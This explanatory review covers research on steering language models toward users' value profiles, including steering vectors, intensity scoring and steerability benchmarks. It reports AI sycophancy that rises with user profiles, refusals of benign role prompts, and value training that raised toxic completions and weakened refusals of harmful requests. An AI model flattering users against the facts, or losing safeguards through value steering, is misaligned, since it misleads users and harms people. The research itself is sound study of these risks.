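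Steering takes little compute to run if the operator has access to the model's internals. VISTA adds one vector per user, whereas a model given a prompt with 130 survey answers has to process it again with every question. But the vector works with only one model, so Xu and colleagues would have to retrain the hypernetwork for a new one, while a written profile can be pasted into any model.

A user also can't read a steering vector. Xu and colleagues did find that the main direction along which their vectors varied tracks religious traditionalism on the World Values Survey. The steered model's placement of new respondents on this axis correlated with their real positions at 0.73. This could help a researcher check the system, but it would not let Marta delete a value she rejects or move caring above tradition, as she could in a written profile.

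## How precisely do models express the value and strength requested?

An operator can set a steering vector's strength to 0.7 or a value's weight to 80%, but the model's answer may not express the value to that degree. If a user wants success to matter a lot and tradition to matter slightly, an answer that stresses both equally doesn't meet the request.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, add strength to the definition of steerable pluralism. A user asks a question x and makes several requests, each pairing a value aᵢ with a strength λᵢ. A model is steerable if its answer y satisfies

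I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ for every request i

where I is the measured intensity of the value in the answer, from −10 for strong opposition to +10 for strong support. The earlier definition asked only for an answer consistent with the stated perspective. This one also rules out answers that overdo a value, and it requires the model to satisfy all the requests at once. But the test is only as good as the measurement I, which is hard to get right.

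### Why direct ratings are unreliable

To measure intensity, Kim and colleagues had several language models directly rate texts from −10 to +10. They used 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value and compared the ratings with scores derived from rankings.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that changed sign between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between a text's highest and lowest score | 7.1 points | 2.8 points |
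| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

In nearly half of cases, one model rated a text as supporting a value while another rated it as opposing that value. Models agree much more about which of two texts supports a value more strongly. Even when scores came from rankings, 29% changed sign, although the smaller gaps suggest that many of these texts were close to neutral.

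These results are a reason to be cautious about other studies of value steering, many of which, including Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, rely on direct ratings from one model. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces random error but not a judge's consistent bias.

### Ranking an answer among reference texts

Kim and colleagues first built a database of reference texts with known intensities. For each of 32 values, they collected up to 10,000 short texts and had language models compare them in pairs. A panel of seven models then flagged implausible scores for people to review. For benevolence, "Rescuing people from concentration camps" scores +8.5, and a confession of not helping an old lady up scores −7.5.

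To score a new answer, a judge model compares it with five reference texts from different parts of the scale. It ranks all six from most supportive to most opposed, then repeats this twice with other reference texts. The researchers chose Gemma 3 27B as the judge because it was least influenced by the order of the texts.

The Plackett–Luce model turns these rankings into a score. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, in which the judge picks the strongest text, then the strongest of those left, and so on. If θ₁ is the strength of the text ranked first and θₖ that of the text ranked last, the probability of the ranking is

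P = Π_j e^(θ_j) / (e^(θ_j) + e^(θ_(j+1)) + … + e^(θ_k))

Suppose there are only two reference texts, A with a strength of 1 and B with a strength of −1, and the judge ranks the new answer between them. If the answer's unknown strength is θ, this ranking has the probability

P = e¹ / (e¹ + e^θ + e⁻¹) × e^θ / (e^θ + e⁻¹)

The probability is 0.31 if θ is −1.5, 0.49 if θ is 0 and 0.33 if θ is 1.5. It is highest when θ is about 0.06, so the best estimate puts the answer almost halfway between the reference texts. If a second ranking puts the answer above both A and B, the best fit to the two rankings rises to about 1.3. An answer that came first in every ranking would have no finite best fit, so the system caps its score at that of the strongest reference text it was ranked against. Finally, the system converts the estimate to the scale from −10 to +10.

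Twenty-five people checked the results. The database scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. The people agreed with the database 85% of the time about which of two texts expressed a value more strongly.

Kim and colleagues fitted the scale separately for each value, which limits its use for value profiles. Scores of +5 for both caring and tradition do not mean that the two values are equally strong. The scores can show whether Marta's answer expresses more caring than before, but not whether caring now outranks tradition.

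### Ten models and four strengths

The steering tests used 500 questions and 32 values, including 12 Schwartz values as well as moral foundations, duties and rights. One kind of prompt described a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of these values, and the model answered as that person. A second kind did not name the value but included three texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with. The researchers measured how far each answer moved from the model's unsteered answer.

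They tested ten models that were in wide use at the time, none of which is a leading model today. The models fell into three groups:

| Response to steering | Models |
|---|---|
| Weak | Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Moderate | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.1 |
| Strong | Grok 4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B |

The groups differed most when the prompt asked for opposition to prosocial values such as benevolence and universalism. One prompt described someone who strongly rejects the well-being of the people close to them and has to choose between donating to charity and buying a luxury. Gemini's answer began, "Charity? Why on earth would I do that?" Phi-4 recommended splitting the money between the two. Claude declined to play the role, and refusals like this are one reason it moved so little. Qwen3 repeated the requested attitude but made the choice a generous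 person would make, giving the money to charity and explaining that this would go against the interests of the people it cared about.

Replacing the named value with the user's own texts did not change the models' ranking but weakened the strongest effects. A system that infers strength from a user's past statements may therefore get a milder answer than one that states it directly.

Some values, including conformity, barely moved in either direction. Hedonism and most rights rose on request but were hard to lower. Security was already so prominent in unsteered answers that it could hardly rise further, so a model can score high on security without having responded to the request. One set of results gives the average intensity after steering in each direction. The last column covers the indirect approach of prompting the model to reject two related values instead of the value itself.

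| Value | Asked to support it | Asked to reject it | Asked to reject two related values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +6.5 | −3.3 | −3.7 (caring, dependability) |
| Humility | +6.7 | +2.5 | +4.0 (conformity, benevolence) |
| Conformity | +7.1 | +4.7 | −1.7 (rules, interpersonal conformity) |
| Face | +7.6 | +5.1 | +3.9 (power, security) |

When told to reject conformity, the model still gave answers that supported it, at +4.7. Telling it to reject the two parts of conformity instead worked far better, perhaps because the parts are more specific, but the same approach gave worse results for humility.

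How much this resistance matters depends on what users want. Joel ranks caring low but doesn't reject it, and none of the four strengths means "matters less than the rest". A model that can't be made to oppose caring could still serve him well, as long as it puts achievement first when the two conflict.

The tests also don't fully cover the study's own definition, because "slightly values" has no agreed number on the scale. The main results therefore show how far each answer moved, but not how close it came to the requested strength. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models don't always give exact control, especially for negative requests and for several values at once.

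### Several requests at once

Models combined two similar values fairly predictably. When the prompt asked for one strongly and the other slightly, the answers shifted toward each in roughly that proportion. Opposed values were harder to combine. When asked to reject both conformity and hedonism, the models often expressed one much less and the other about as much as before, or even slightly more.

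When the prompt specified five values, it asked for one strongly positive, two slightly positive, one slightly negative and one strongly negative. The strongly positive request largely determined the result. Negative requests mostly weakened support for a value without turning it into opposition. A strong request for universalism could reduce conformity even when the prompt asked for slightly more conformity.

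One of these prompts described someone who strongly values pleasure, slightly values success and influence, slightly rejects independence and strongly rejects excitement. The question was again a choice between charity and a luxury, and all six published answers favoured the luxury. Valuing pleasure alone would have led to the same choice. Mistral's answer did bring in the other values, but it relied on the weak inference that someone who rejects excitement would not want to make a sacrifice for a greater cause.

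A real profile has 19 values, so these results are another reason to select a few relevant ones. Selection also matters because Kim and colleagues found that steering toward a value moved answers by similar amounts whether the questions were closely related to the value or had little to do with it. A model told to value tradition may therefore bring tradition into its answers to unrelated questions.

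The effect of a request also fades over long conversations, as it did in Liscio and colleagues' shorter ones. In 100-turn conversations with Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the researchers stated the requested strength of benevolence only at the start. The answers gradually drifted towards neutral, slightly faster when the request was negative. A service could repeat the profile at every turn, though this test doesn't show how well that would work.

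Value profiles can improve a model's predictions even when the model is hard to steer precisely. Kim and colleagues built profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of a survey and had three models predict each group's most common answers to other questions. Phi-4 was among the hardest models to steer, but it gained the most of the three from the profiles, with accuracy rising from 51.2% to 55.7%.

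### Tests of newer models

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They wrote 36 dilemmas between opposed Schwartz values. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse. Each model answered without a role, in the role of someone devoted to one value, and in the role of someone devoted to the other. GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 6, how much each answer resembled that of a person guided by a given value.

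In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the model scored highest on the value in the role devoted to it, lower with no role, and lowest in the opposing role. In a separate test on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, the prompt made one value the "single supreme principle" behind every decision. That value then ranked first of ten in all 20 cases, including power, which had ranked ninth for one model and tenth for the other.

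These models clearly move in the requested direction, but they differ a great deal in how far. The table gives scores relative to each model's own average. The last column is the difference between the supporting and opposing roles, averaged over all ten values.

| Model | Power: supporting role | Power: no role | Benevolence: no role | Benevolence: opposing role | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
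| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.42 | −1.95 | 1.88 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | −1.77 | 2.16 | −0.24 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.42 | −1.61 | 2.36 | −1.98 | 3.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.42 | −1.41 | 1.99 | −1.35 | 3.57 |

All four models put all ten values in the expected order, but GPT-5.6 Sol moved only about a third as far as Gemini 3 Pro. Even when playing someone devoted to power, GPT-5.6 Sol expressed power less than its average across all values. A benchmark that checks only the order would rate the two models as equally steerable.

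Newer models were not consistently easier to steer. GPT-5.6 Sol moved less than GPT-5.2 (1.31 against 1.93), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved more than DeepSeek-V3.2 (3.49 against 2.62). These figures come from direct ratings by a single judge, GPT-4o. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.75, about as well as people's ratings correlated with each other. However, people checked only six of the models, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of them.

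Context can change the values a model expresses even when the user hasn't asked for a change. When Zhang and colleagues added a crisis to the prompt, demanded an immediate choice and banned compromise, all ten models gave security a higher priority and hedonism a lower one. If Joel asks an urgent question, the answer may therefore stress security more than it usually would under his setting.

### Leanings in the models that score answers

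Ghate and colleagues tested six models as judges of answers, including two trained reward models. Without any information about the user, all six leaned towards answers that treated God as unimportant and put little weight on national pride or respect for authority. With user profiles, they were one or two percentage points more accurate for users with secular values.

The researchers also checked whether the models put style ahead of values because the profiles were long. They cut the value statements to four, the same number as the style statements, and made sure at least one value statement was relevant. The models still favoured the answer in the user's preferred style. A model trained on their scores could learn to match a user's tone while missing what the user cares about.

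### The wrong amount and the wrong change

A steered answer can miss its target in two ways. It can change the requested value too much or too little, and it can change something the user never mentioned. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure these errors separately:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

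side effects = change at right angles to the request / size of the actual change

Suppose Marta wants caring to rise by 4 points and tradition to stay the same, but both rise by 3. Miscalibration is 1/4 = 0.25, because caring rose 1 point less than the 4 she wanted. Side effects are 3/√(3² + 3²) ≈ 0.71, because tradition also rose by 3. A score for caring alone would miss the rise in tradition and make this look like a near success.

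Chang and colleagues tested text rewriting rather than values. They asked models to change a passage's reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary or length, which fixed formulas can measure without a judge model. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced median miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.46. Side effects, meaning changes that weren't requested, hardly improved, and even the best Llama model had a median of 0.72. For example, text also became more formal when the researchers asked for it to be harder to read.

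More detailed prompts brought the amount of change closer to what was requested, but side effects remained severe. Reinforcement learning on two attributes cut the average total error from 0.30 to 0.12 but did not reduce side effects, which were 0.15 before training and 0.16 after. This is partly because the model copied 13% of the passages word for word before training, and an unchanged passage has no side effects.

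Spillover between values has the same form, possibly because their directions inside the network overlap. The rewriting results suggest that larger models may become able to express a value at the right strength before they can do so without changing other values, although nobody has run this exact test on values. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a wider set of checks that also covers language quality, general abilities and safety.

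### The expected answer for different reasons

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. If one advises Marta to go home because she cares about her parent and the other because she is traditionally expected to, someone who checks only the recommendation would count both as correct.

*Whose Alignment?* infers priorities from many decisions instead of one answer. It lists the facts of each case and uses a regression to estimate how much each fact influenced the decisions. It does this for an organisation and for a model, then compares the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, where a negative score means opposing priorities.

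They first applied this to 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. The similarity between the ten models' priorities and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Models with more similar priorities predicted the court's decisions more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85, so in this setting accurate predictions were a good sign of similar priorities.

The second test used 600 loan applicants from a historical German dataset, half of them rated good risks. These are three of the five models:

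| Model | Similarity to the lender's priorities | Applicants approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 68.0% | 48.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 37.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 5.5% | 52.5% |

The accuracy figures are close, but GPT-5.4-mini approved applicants about twelve times as often as DeepSeek. Rejecting everyone would have scored 50%, which weakens the evidence. It shows that very different policies can earn similar scores, but not that a model can be mostly right while following the wrong priorities.

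The researchers then gave the models the lender's own weights. The models relied more on relevant facts, and their average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But four of the five relied less on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, a factor the lender had counted. It is probably good that they departed from the policy here, but measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the departure.

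The models' explanations did not reliably reflect their priorities. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, yet once it had the lender's weights, its decisions gave that fact a weight of only 0.03. An answer to Marta could likewise express a great deal of caring and score well on VALUEFLOW's scale, even if caring had no effect on the recommendation. A designer could check by varying the parent's health, the salary or the help available from siblings across many versions of her question. If the recommendation changes with the parent's needs but rarely with the salary, the model is probably following her priorities.

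## Does steering by values make answers less safe or less sound?

An answer that matches a user's values can still be harmful, inaccurate or badly reasoned. If Joel asks about his ailing parent, the model might emphasise a value so much that it tells him people who need care are a burden on successful people. It might also misstate a fact to suit his priorities, such as giving half the real price of a care home, or advise him to stay in his job for reasons that apply equally well to leaving it.

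### Harmful text from models trained on value profiles

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 154 versions of an old model, Llama 2 7B, each on a different profile of the ten original Schwartz values. Fourteen profiles were artificial. Ten of these rated one value 6 and the others 1, and four rated all the values in one higher-order group 6 and the others 1. The other 140 profiles came from European Social Survey respondents whose answers were closest to the artificial profiles. Each model learned to write arguments that suited its profile and to rate its agreement with statements about values.

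The researchers then had the models complete sentence openings. One set contained 3,000 openings that tend to draw out toxic text, and the models completed each ten times. The table gives the share of these openings for which a classifier rated at least one completion as toxic. Another set described members of disfavoured social groups, and the last column gives the share of completions that portrayed them negatively.

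| Version of Llama 2 7B | Openings with a toxic completion | Negative portrayals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on value profiles (average of 154 models) | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| Trained on general instructions | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained to summarise dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |

Value training nearly doubled the share of openings with a toxic completion, even though only five of the more than 8,000 training arguments had a toxicity score above 50%. Negative portrayals also rose, but this is weaker evidence against value profiles because every kind of training increased them, and training on dialogue summaries increased them most. Putting the profile in the prompt hardly affected toxicity but more than doubled negative portrayals.

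Gemma 3 27B, a larger and newer model, had a similar problem. Its negative portrayals rose from 16.8% to 18.0% after value training and to 23.8% with a profile in the prompt.

### Which values went with which harms

Choi and colleagues next gave the 154 models 1,030 harmful requests from two collections. They used regression to estimate how the strength of each value in a profile related to each kind of harm. The table lists some of the links they highlight and the human studies they cite.

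| Value | More harmful answers about | Fewer harmful answers about | Findings about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Physical violence, deception, terrorism | More interpersonal violence |
| Hedonism | Sexual content, physical harm | None highlighted | More delinquency, less respect for legal norms |
| Achievement | None highlighted | Hate speech, sexual content | Less direct violence |
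| Security | None highlighted | Illegal financial advice | Less white-collar crime |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | None highlighted | More political activism, less violence |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the models behave like people with the same values, but the match is only partial. People who value power tend to be more violent, while the models that valued power gave fewer harmful answers about physical violence. The researchers attribute this difference to the training data, in which arguments about power often condemn violence. They have no firm explanation for the link between universalism and deception. With ten values and 25 categories of harm, there were 250 possible links, so about a dozen would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

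The models had trained on arguments, so they may also have learned to justify whatever a prompt contained, including a prejudice. That habit would have little to do with values. Five of the eight answers the researchers publish to illustrate these links begin with "Because", including a response to a request for tweets glorifying violence, which doesn't ask for a reason.

The links show that some value-trained models gave more harmful answers than others, but not that value training made Llama 2 more harmful overall. The researchers looked more closely at three of the strongest links, using 11 models trained to prioritise the relevant value in each case. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance with the harmful request.

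| Type of request | Value the models prioritised | Full compliance, original model | Full compliance, value-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | Self-direction | 65% | 56% |
| Deception | Universalism | 40% | 41% |
| Political campaigning | Universalism | 51% | 32% |

Even with the value most closely linked to each harm, the trained models were no more compliant with harmful requests than the original, except for a one-point difference on deception. The large rise in toxicity seen when the models completed sentences didn't carry over to these requests. The original model had few safeguards to lose, so a modern chatbot could behave differently.

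### What happened with newer models

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested models with 8 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. They studied 15 traits that a text can express, such as empathy, honesty, creativity and deception, so this is a related experiment more than a replication. For each trait, they took pairs of answers from existing training data in which only one answer expressed the trait, then trained the models to prefer that answer. They also instructed the models in the prompt to express the trait.

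The models then received 500 harmful instructions. They refused more often than the original models after training on empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less often after training on violence or deception. Training on creativity reduced refusals the most. This may be because the more inventive of two answers is often the one that complies, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Like Choi and colleagues' results, these show that the effect on safety depends on the value. They also show that a harmless-sounding value can weaken a model's safeguards more than an obviously bad one. Models trained on violence expressed it in only about 3% of their answers to ordinary political prompts, yet they refused fewer harmful instructions. Checking a steered model's everyday answers would therefore not be enough to show that it is safe.

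### Refusing to answer as someone with unwelcome values

A model can also respond to value steering by refusing to answer. Kim and colleagues measured refusals in the ten models they steered at four strengths. Refusals were most common when the prompt described someone who strongly rejects a value, and relatively rare when it asked for support of a value. gpt-oss-20b and Claude Sonnet 4 refused fairly often, while Grok 4 was among the models that refused least.

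All the models except gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4 refused less when the prompt contained texts the user had supposedly written instead of a description of the user's values. Refusals therefore seem to depend partly on how openly the prompt states an attitude. Claude's response to the prompt with the user's texts was also milder. On the choice between charity and a luxury, it said it couldn't infer the user's character from isolated statements, then listed some considerations and asked what mattered most to the user.

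The models differed most on benevolence and universalism. When the prompt asked them to oppose these values, Claude and Phi-4 both barely shifted their answers toward opposition, but Claude refused much more often, while Phi-4 usually answered without adopting the requested attitude. A test that measures only the values in their answers would make the two models look equally hard to steer.

A model's refusal rate doesn't necessarily show how safe its answers are, because many of the questions were ordinary. Refusing to discuss a donation protects nobody, and Gemini's reply about charity, though contemptuous, didn't help anyone do harm.

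### A different emphasis or a different fact

Suppose a good care home costs $6,000 a month. Joel's answer might open with his salary being enough to cover the fees, and Marta's with how rarely she could visit if she kept her job. If both answers include the price, they differ only in emphasis. If Marta's answer gave the price as $9,000, steering would have changed a fact. Leaving the price out would be a less clear case, because every sentence in her answer could be true and the answer could still mislead her.

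In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, steering changed more than the answer's emphasis. The question contained a stereotype about Mexican immigrants and work. The original Llama 2 rejected the stereotype and described immigrants' labour on railways and farms. A model trained to put stimulation above everything else accepted it and claimed that government assistance meant they didn't have to work as much. This answer is both harmful and unsupported, so steering can make an answer less safe and less sound at the same time.

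Standard tests of knowledge suggest that training on values need not reduce a model's general accuracy. Arora and colleagues found almost no change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, scores rose for the versions of Llama and Mistral already trained to follow instructions, particularly after training on honesty, but fell for the version of Llama without instruction training. However, a user's values have little bearing on most exam questions, so these tests would probably miss a distortion that appears only when a fact is inconvenient for the user.

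Training a model to change its tone can also make it less accurate, even when no one asks it to change any facts. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment published in *Nature* in April 2026, in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained GPT-4 and several open models to be warmer. The models then made more errors on factual questions, including medical ones. This is only indirect evidence about value profiles, because warmth is closer to style than to a personal value.

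Political profiles come closer to describing a user's values. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes personas built from statements on issues that divide Republican and Democratic voters in the United States. The statements did not name a party, but ChatGPT's answers still changed with the persona. The researchers did not check the facts in those answers, so the answers may have differed only in emphasis.

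*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes two fact-checking bots, one designed to lean left and the other right, whose accuracy depended partly on the websites each could use. A bot's political leaning can therefore affect its accuracy through its sources, even if the model reports them faithfully. A service could avoid this by searching the same sources for every user and applying the value profile only when it writes the advice.

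Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system doesn't steer answers to purely factual questions, but Marta's question mixes facts with a decision, so the profile would affect the whole answer. To check whether the profile changes the facts, one could write answers for two opposite profiles, list the factual claims in each, and look for contradictions. If the care home costs $6,000 in one answer and $9,000 in the other, at least one figure is wrong. This check would miss an error that appears in both answers, but steering probably wouldn't have caused it.

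### When the reasoning suffers

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's model judge rated steered answers as less logical than unsteered ones, but human judges saw a smaller drop.

Some steered answers contradict themselves, which is a flaw regardless of the reader's values. Kim and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b texts by a supposed user who opposed benevolence, and asked it about choosing between charity and a luxury. Its answer began "You'd put the charity first" but ended with the conclusion that the user would almost certainly skip the donation.

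An assigned identity can have a large effect on a model's answers. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that language models scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tests when they answered as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. The models relied on false assumptions about disability, even on questions that had nothing to do with it. The experiment assigned identities rather than values, and the models are now old, but the result is another reason to describe what a user cares about instead of who they are.

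*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) covers 1,500 personas with different worldviews and ways of reasoning. On one subjective labelling task, the model's agreement with human labels ranged from 0.42 with the worst persona to 0.79 with the best, where 1 is perfect agreement. These are the extremes of 1,500 results, so the typical effect must be smaller. But the range is wide enough to matter if a service lets a user's profile influence how the model judges evidence as well as what it recommends.

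More reassuringly, Arora and colleagues found that training on values barely changed a model's scores on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. Value training can evidently leave a model's ability to reason intact, although the model could still use that ability to defend a hasty conclusion when giving advice.

### Would milder profiles and a safety rule be enough?

Much of the harm may come from crude or extreme profiles. A profile that rates one value 6 and the other nine 1 describes someone who cares only about that value, and few people are like that. In Kim and colleagues' study, refusals were also most common when the prompt asked for strong rejection of a value. The targeted prompt only lists some values as lower priorities, so it would probably avoid many of these refusals.

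The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Choi and colleagues averaged the toxicity results over all 154 models, so the averages don't show whether the 14 artificial profiles account for most of the toxicity. The 140 real profiles can't settle this either, because the researchers chose people who resembled the extremes. At least one real profile produced very toxic text. A model trained on the answers of a survey respondent who valued self-direction completed a sentence about a band with a string of obscenities that the classifier scored at 90% for toxicity. Neither group of profiles represents an ordinary user with several strong values that restrain each other.

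Choi and colleagues also tested whether a short instruction could limit the harm. In one version, they told the model to be helpful and safe. In another, they told it that it might hold the value linked to the harm, and added "please disregard this value in this particular context". The table shows the share of harmful requests that the value-trained models fully complied with.

| Type of request | Value to disregard | No instruction | Be safe | Disregard the value | Both |
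|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | Self-direction | 56% | 26% | 13% | 15% |
| Deception | Universalism | 41% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| Political campaigning | Universalism | 32% | 17% | 15% | 10% |

Both instructions helped a lot. Telling the model to disregard the value did at least as well as telling it to be safe, which supports the idea that the value contributed to the harm. But the test didn't include an instruction to disregard an unrelated value. The original Llama 2 also became less compliant when told to disregard a value it had never been trained to hold (from 65% to 54% on adult content), so part of the benefit may come from any instruction that signals caution.

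On three newer models that had no value training, the general safety instruction reduced the average harmfulness score more than the value instruction did in seven of nine comparisons. Using both instructions reduced the score more than the safety instruction alone did in only two.

The value instruction is also harder to use in practice because, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, the system first has to identify which value is linked to the harm. It could easily misclassify a legitimate request. For example, someone who cares deeply about universalism might ask for help with a campaign for refugees. If the system treated this as harmful campaigning, it would set aside the value that mattered most to the user.

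A fixed floor applies the same limits to everyone, so there is no need to identify which value makes answers less safe. The general safety instruction is a very simple floor. It roughly halved full compliance on two of the three types of request, but the value-trained models still fully complied with 17% to 26% of them. A separate checker such as Watson and colleagues' superego can be stricter, though it also refuses some harmless tasks. They reported no test of how well its limits hold when a user's own principles conflict with them.

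A floor also has to hold when people deliberately assign a model harmful values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) recommends safeguards and adversarial testing to address this risk.

A floor like this can stop a model from helping with fraud, but it would do little to prevent a wrong price for a care home or a recommendation that doesn't follow from its reasons. Those errors don't break any safety rule, so a service has to look for them separately by checking facts against common sources and comparing the reasoning in steered and unsteered answers.

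## What can value-matched answers do to users and public debate?

A value-matched answer can leave the user worse off even if it avoids the harmful and inaccurate content that steering sometimes causes. It might confirm a bad plan, or omit the argument that would have changed the user's mind. Other people could also misuse the user's value profile, either to persuade the user or to learn what the user believes.

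### Agreeing with someone's values or with their conclusions

Models often agree with users who need correcting, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Value steering could encourage this, because a steered model has to follow the user's priorities and may start agreeing with the user's beliefs and plans as well.

Suppose Joel, who ranks financial safety near the top of his values, writes that he expects a promotion and is about to put all his savings into his employer's shares. A sycophantic answer would praise his ambition. An answer that reasons from his values would advise against the plan, because he would lose his salary and savings together if the company failed. But agreement isn't always a fault. The model has nothing to correct if Joel says he cares more about his career than about living near his family.

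Stored information about a user seems to increase sycophancy in many models. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't at least suggest that the poster was in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, or with a short memory profile extracted from that history.

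| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Conversations without personal details also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

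Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test at Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a doubtful claim, and labelled each claim as false, contested or unverifiable so that they could count only agreement the claim didn't deserve. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. Every model got worse, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

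A profile of the wrong person made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points, while long conversations with personal content raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they belonged to a different user, so length alone isn't the problem. The profile's effect fell to 3.9 points when the long science conversation came between the profile and the message. The profile did the most harm when it was close to the question, which is where a value prompt usually appears.

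The two studies defined sycophancy differently, which probably explains much of the gap between 7 and 45 points. Neither used value profiles. A short list of priorities gives a model less personal information to use for flattery, but nobody has tested whether that reduces sycophancy. The small changes in GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus at least show that a model can use a profile without becoming much more sycophantic.

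Training can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, that a judge might confuse with agreement, and had a model write marking criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training towards these values and 36.9% after training towards their opposites. The gap is small, but someone who values harmony hasn't asked for false reassurance. A developer could catch the mistake in the harmony criteria by reading them.

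Flattery matters because it may change what people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it than people who had talked to a chatbot designed to resist flattery. This result doesn't show that people would do better without any chatbot.

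One possible remedy is to have the model decide whether it needs the profile before it answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on five models in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. On a scale where 100 means no sycophancy, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal information. But part of their measure counts any drift towards the user's preferences as a fault. When they reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers reversed too. Value steering is supposed to have this effect on questions about what to prioritise. A fairer test would keep the user's values fixed, vary whether the user's factual claim is true, and check that the model corrects the false version.

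### Do value-matched answers narrow what people hear?

The argument that value-matched answers entrench people's views depends on a feedback loop. Marta gets advice that starts from family, acts on it, and rates the next few answers accordingly. A system that infers values from her ratings then gives family even more weight. After a year, she may have seen hardly any good arguments for putting her career first.

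She might not notice, either. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* contrasts search engines, which rank separate sources, with chatbots, which merge those sources into one account and settle their disagreements. A reader can scroll past the first search result to the others, but she can't see what a chatbot left out.

Some evidence suggests that user profiles make answers narrower. Wang and colleagues combined 50 profiles with 100 requests for advice, and identified which of about 20 possible suggestions would be useful to each user. Averaged over 13 models, answers without a profile mentioned 81% of the suggestions useful to that user, and answers with one mentioned 43%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a regression in the same paper apparently estimates the loss at only about 5.5 points. The profiles also described traits such as age, health and profession more than values.

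AI chat can narrow what people see even without user profiles. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes an experiment on a live-events website that kept no profiles. People using an AI chat saw less of the catalogue than people using ordinary search. The chat tended to show people the kinds of events they already had in mind.

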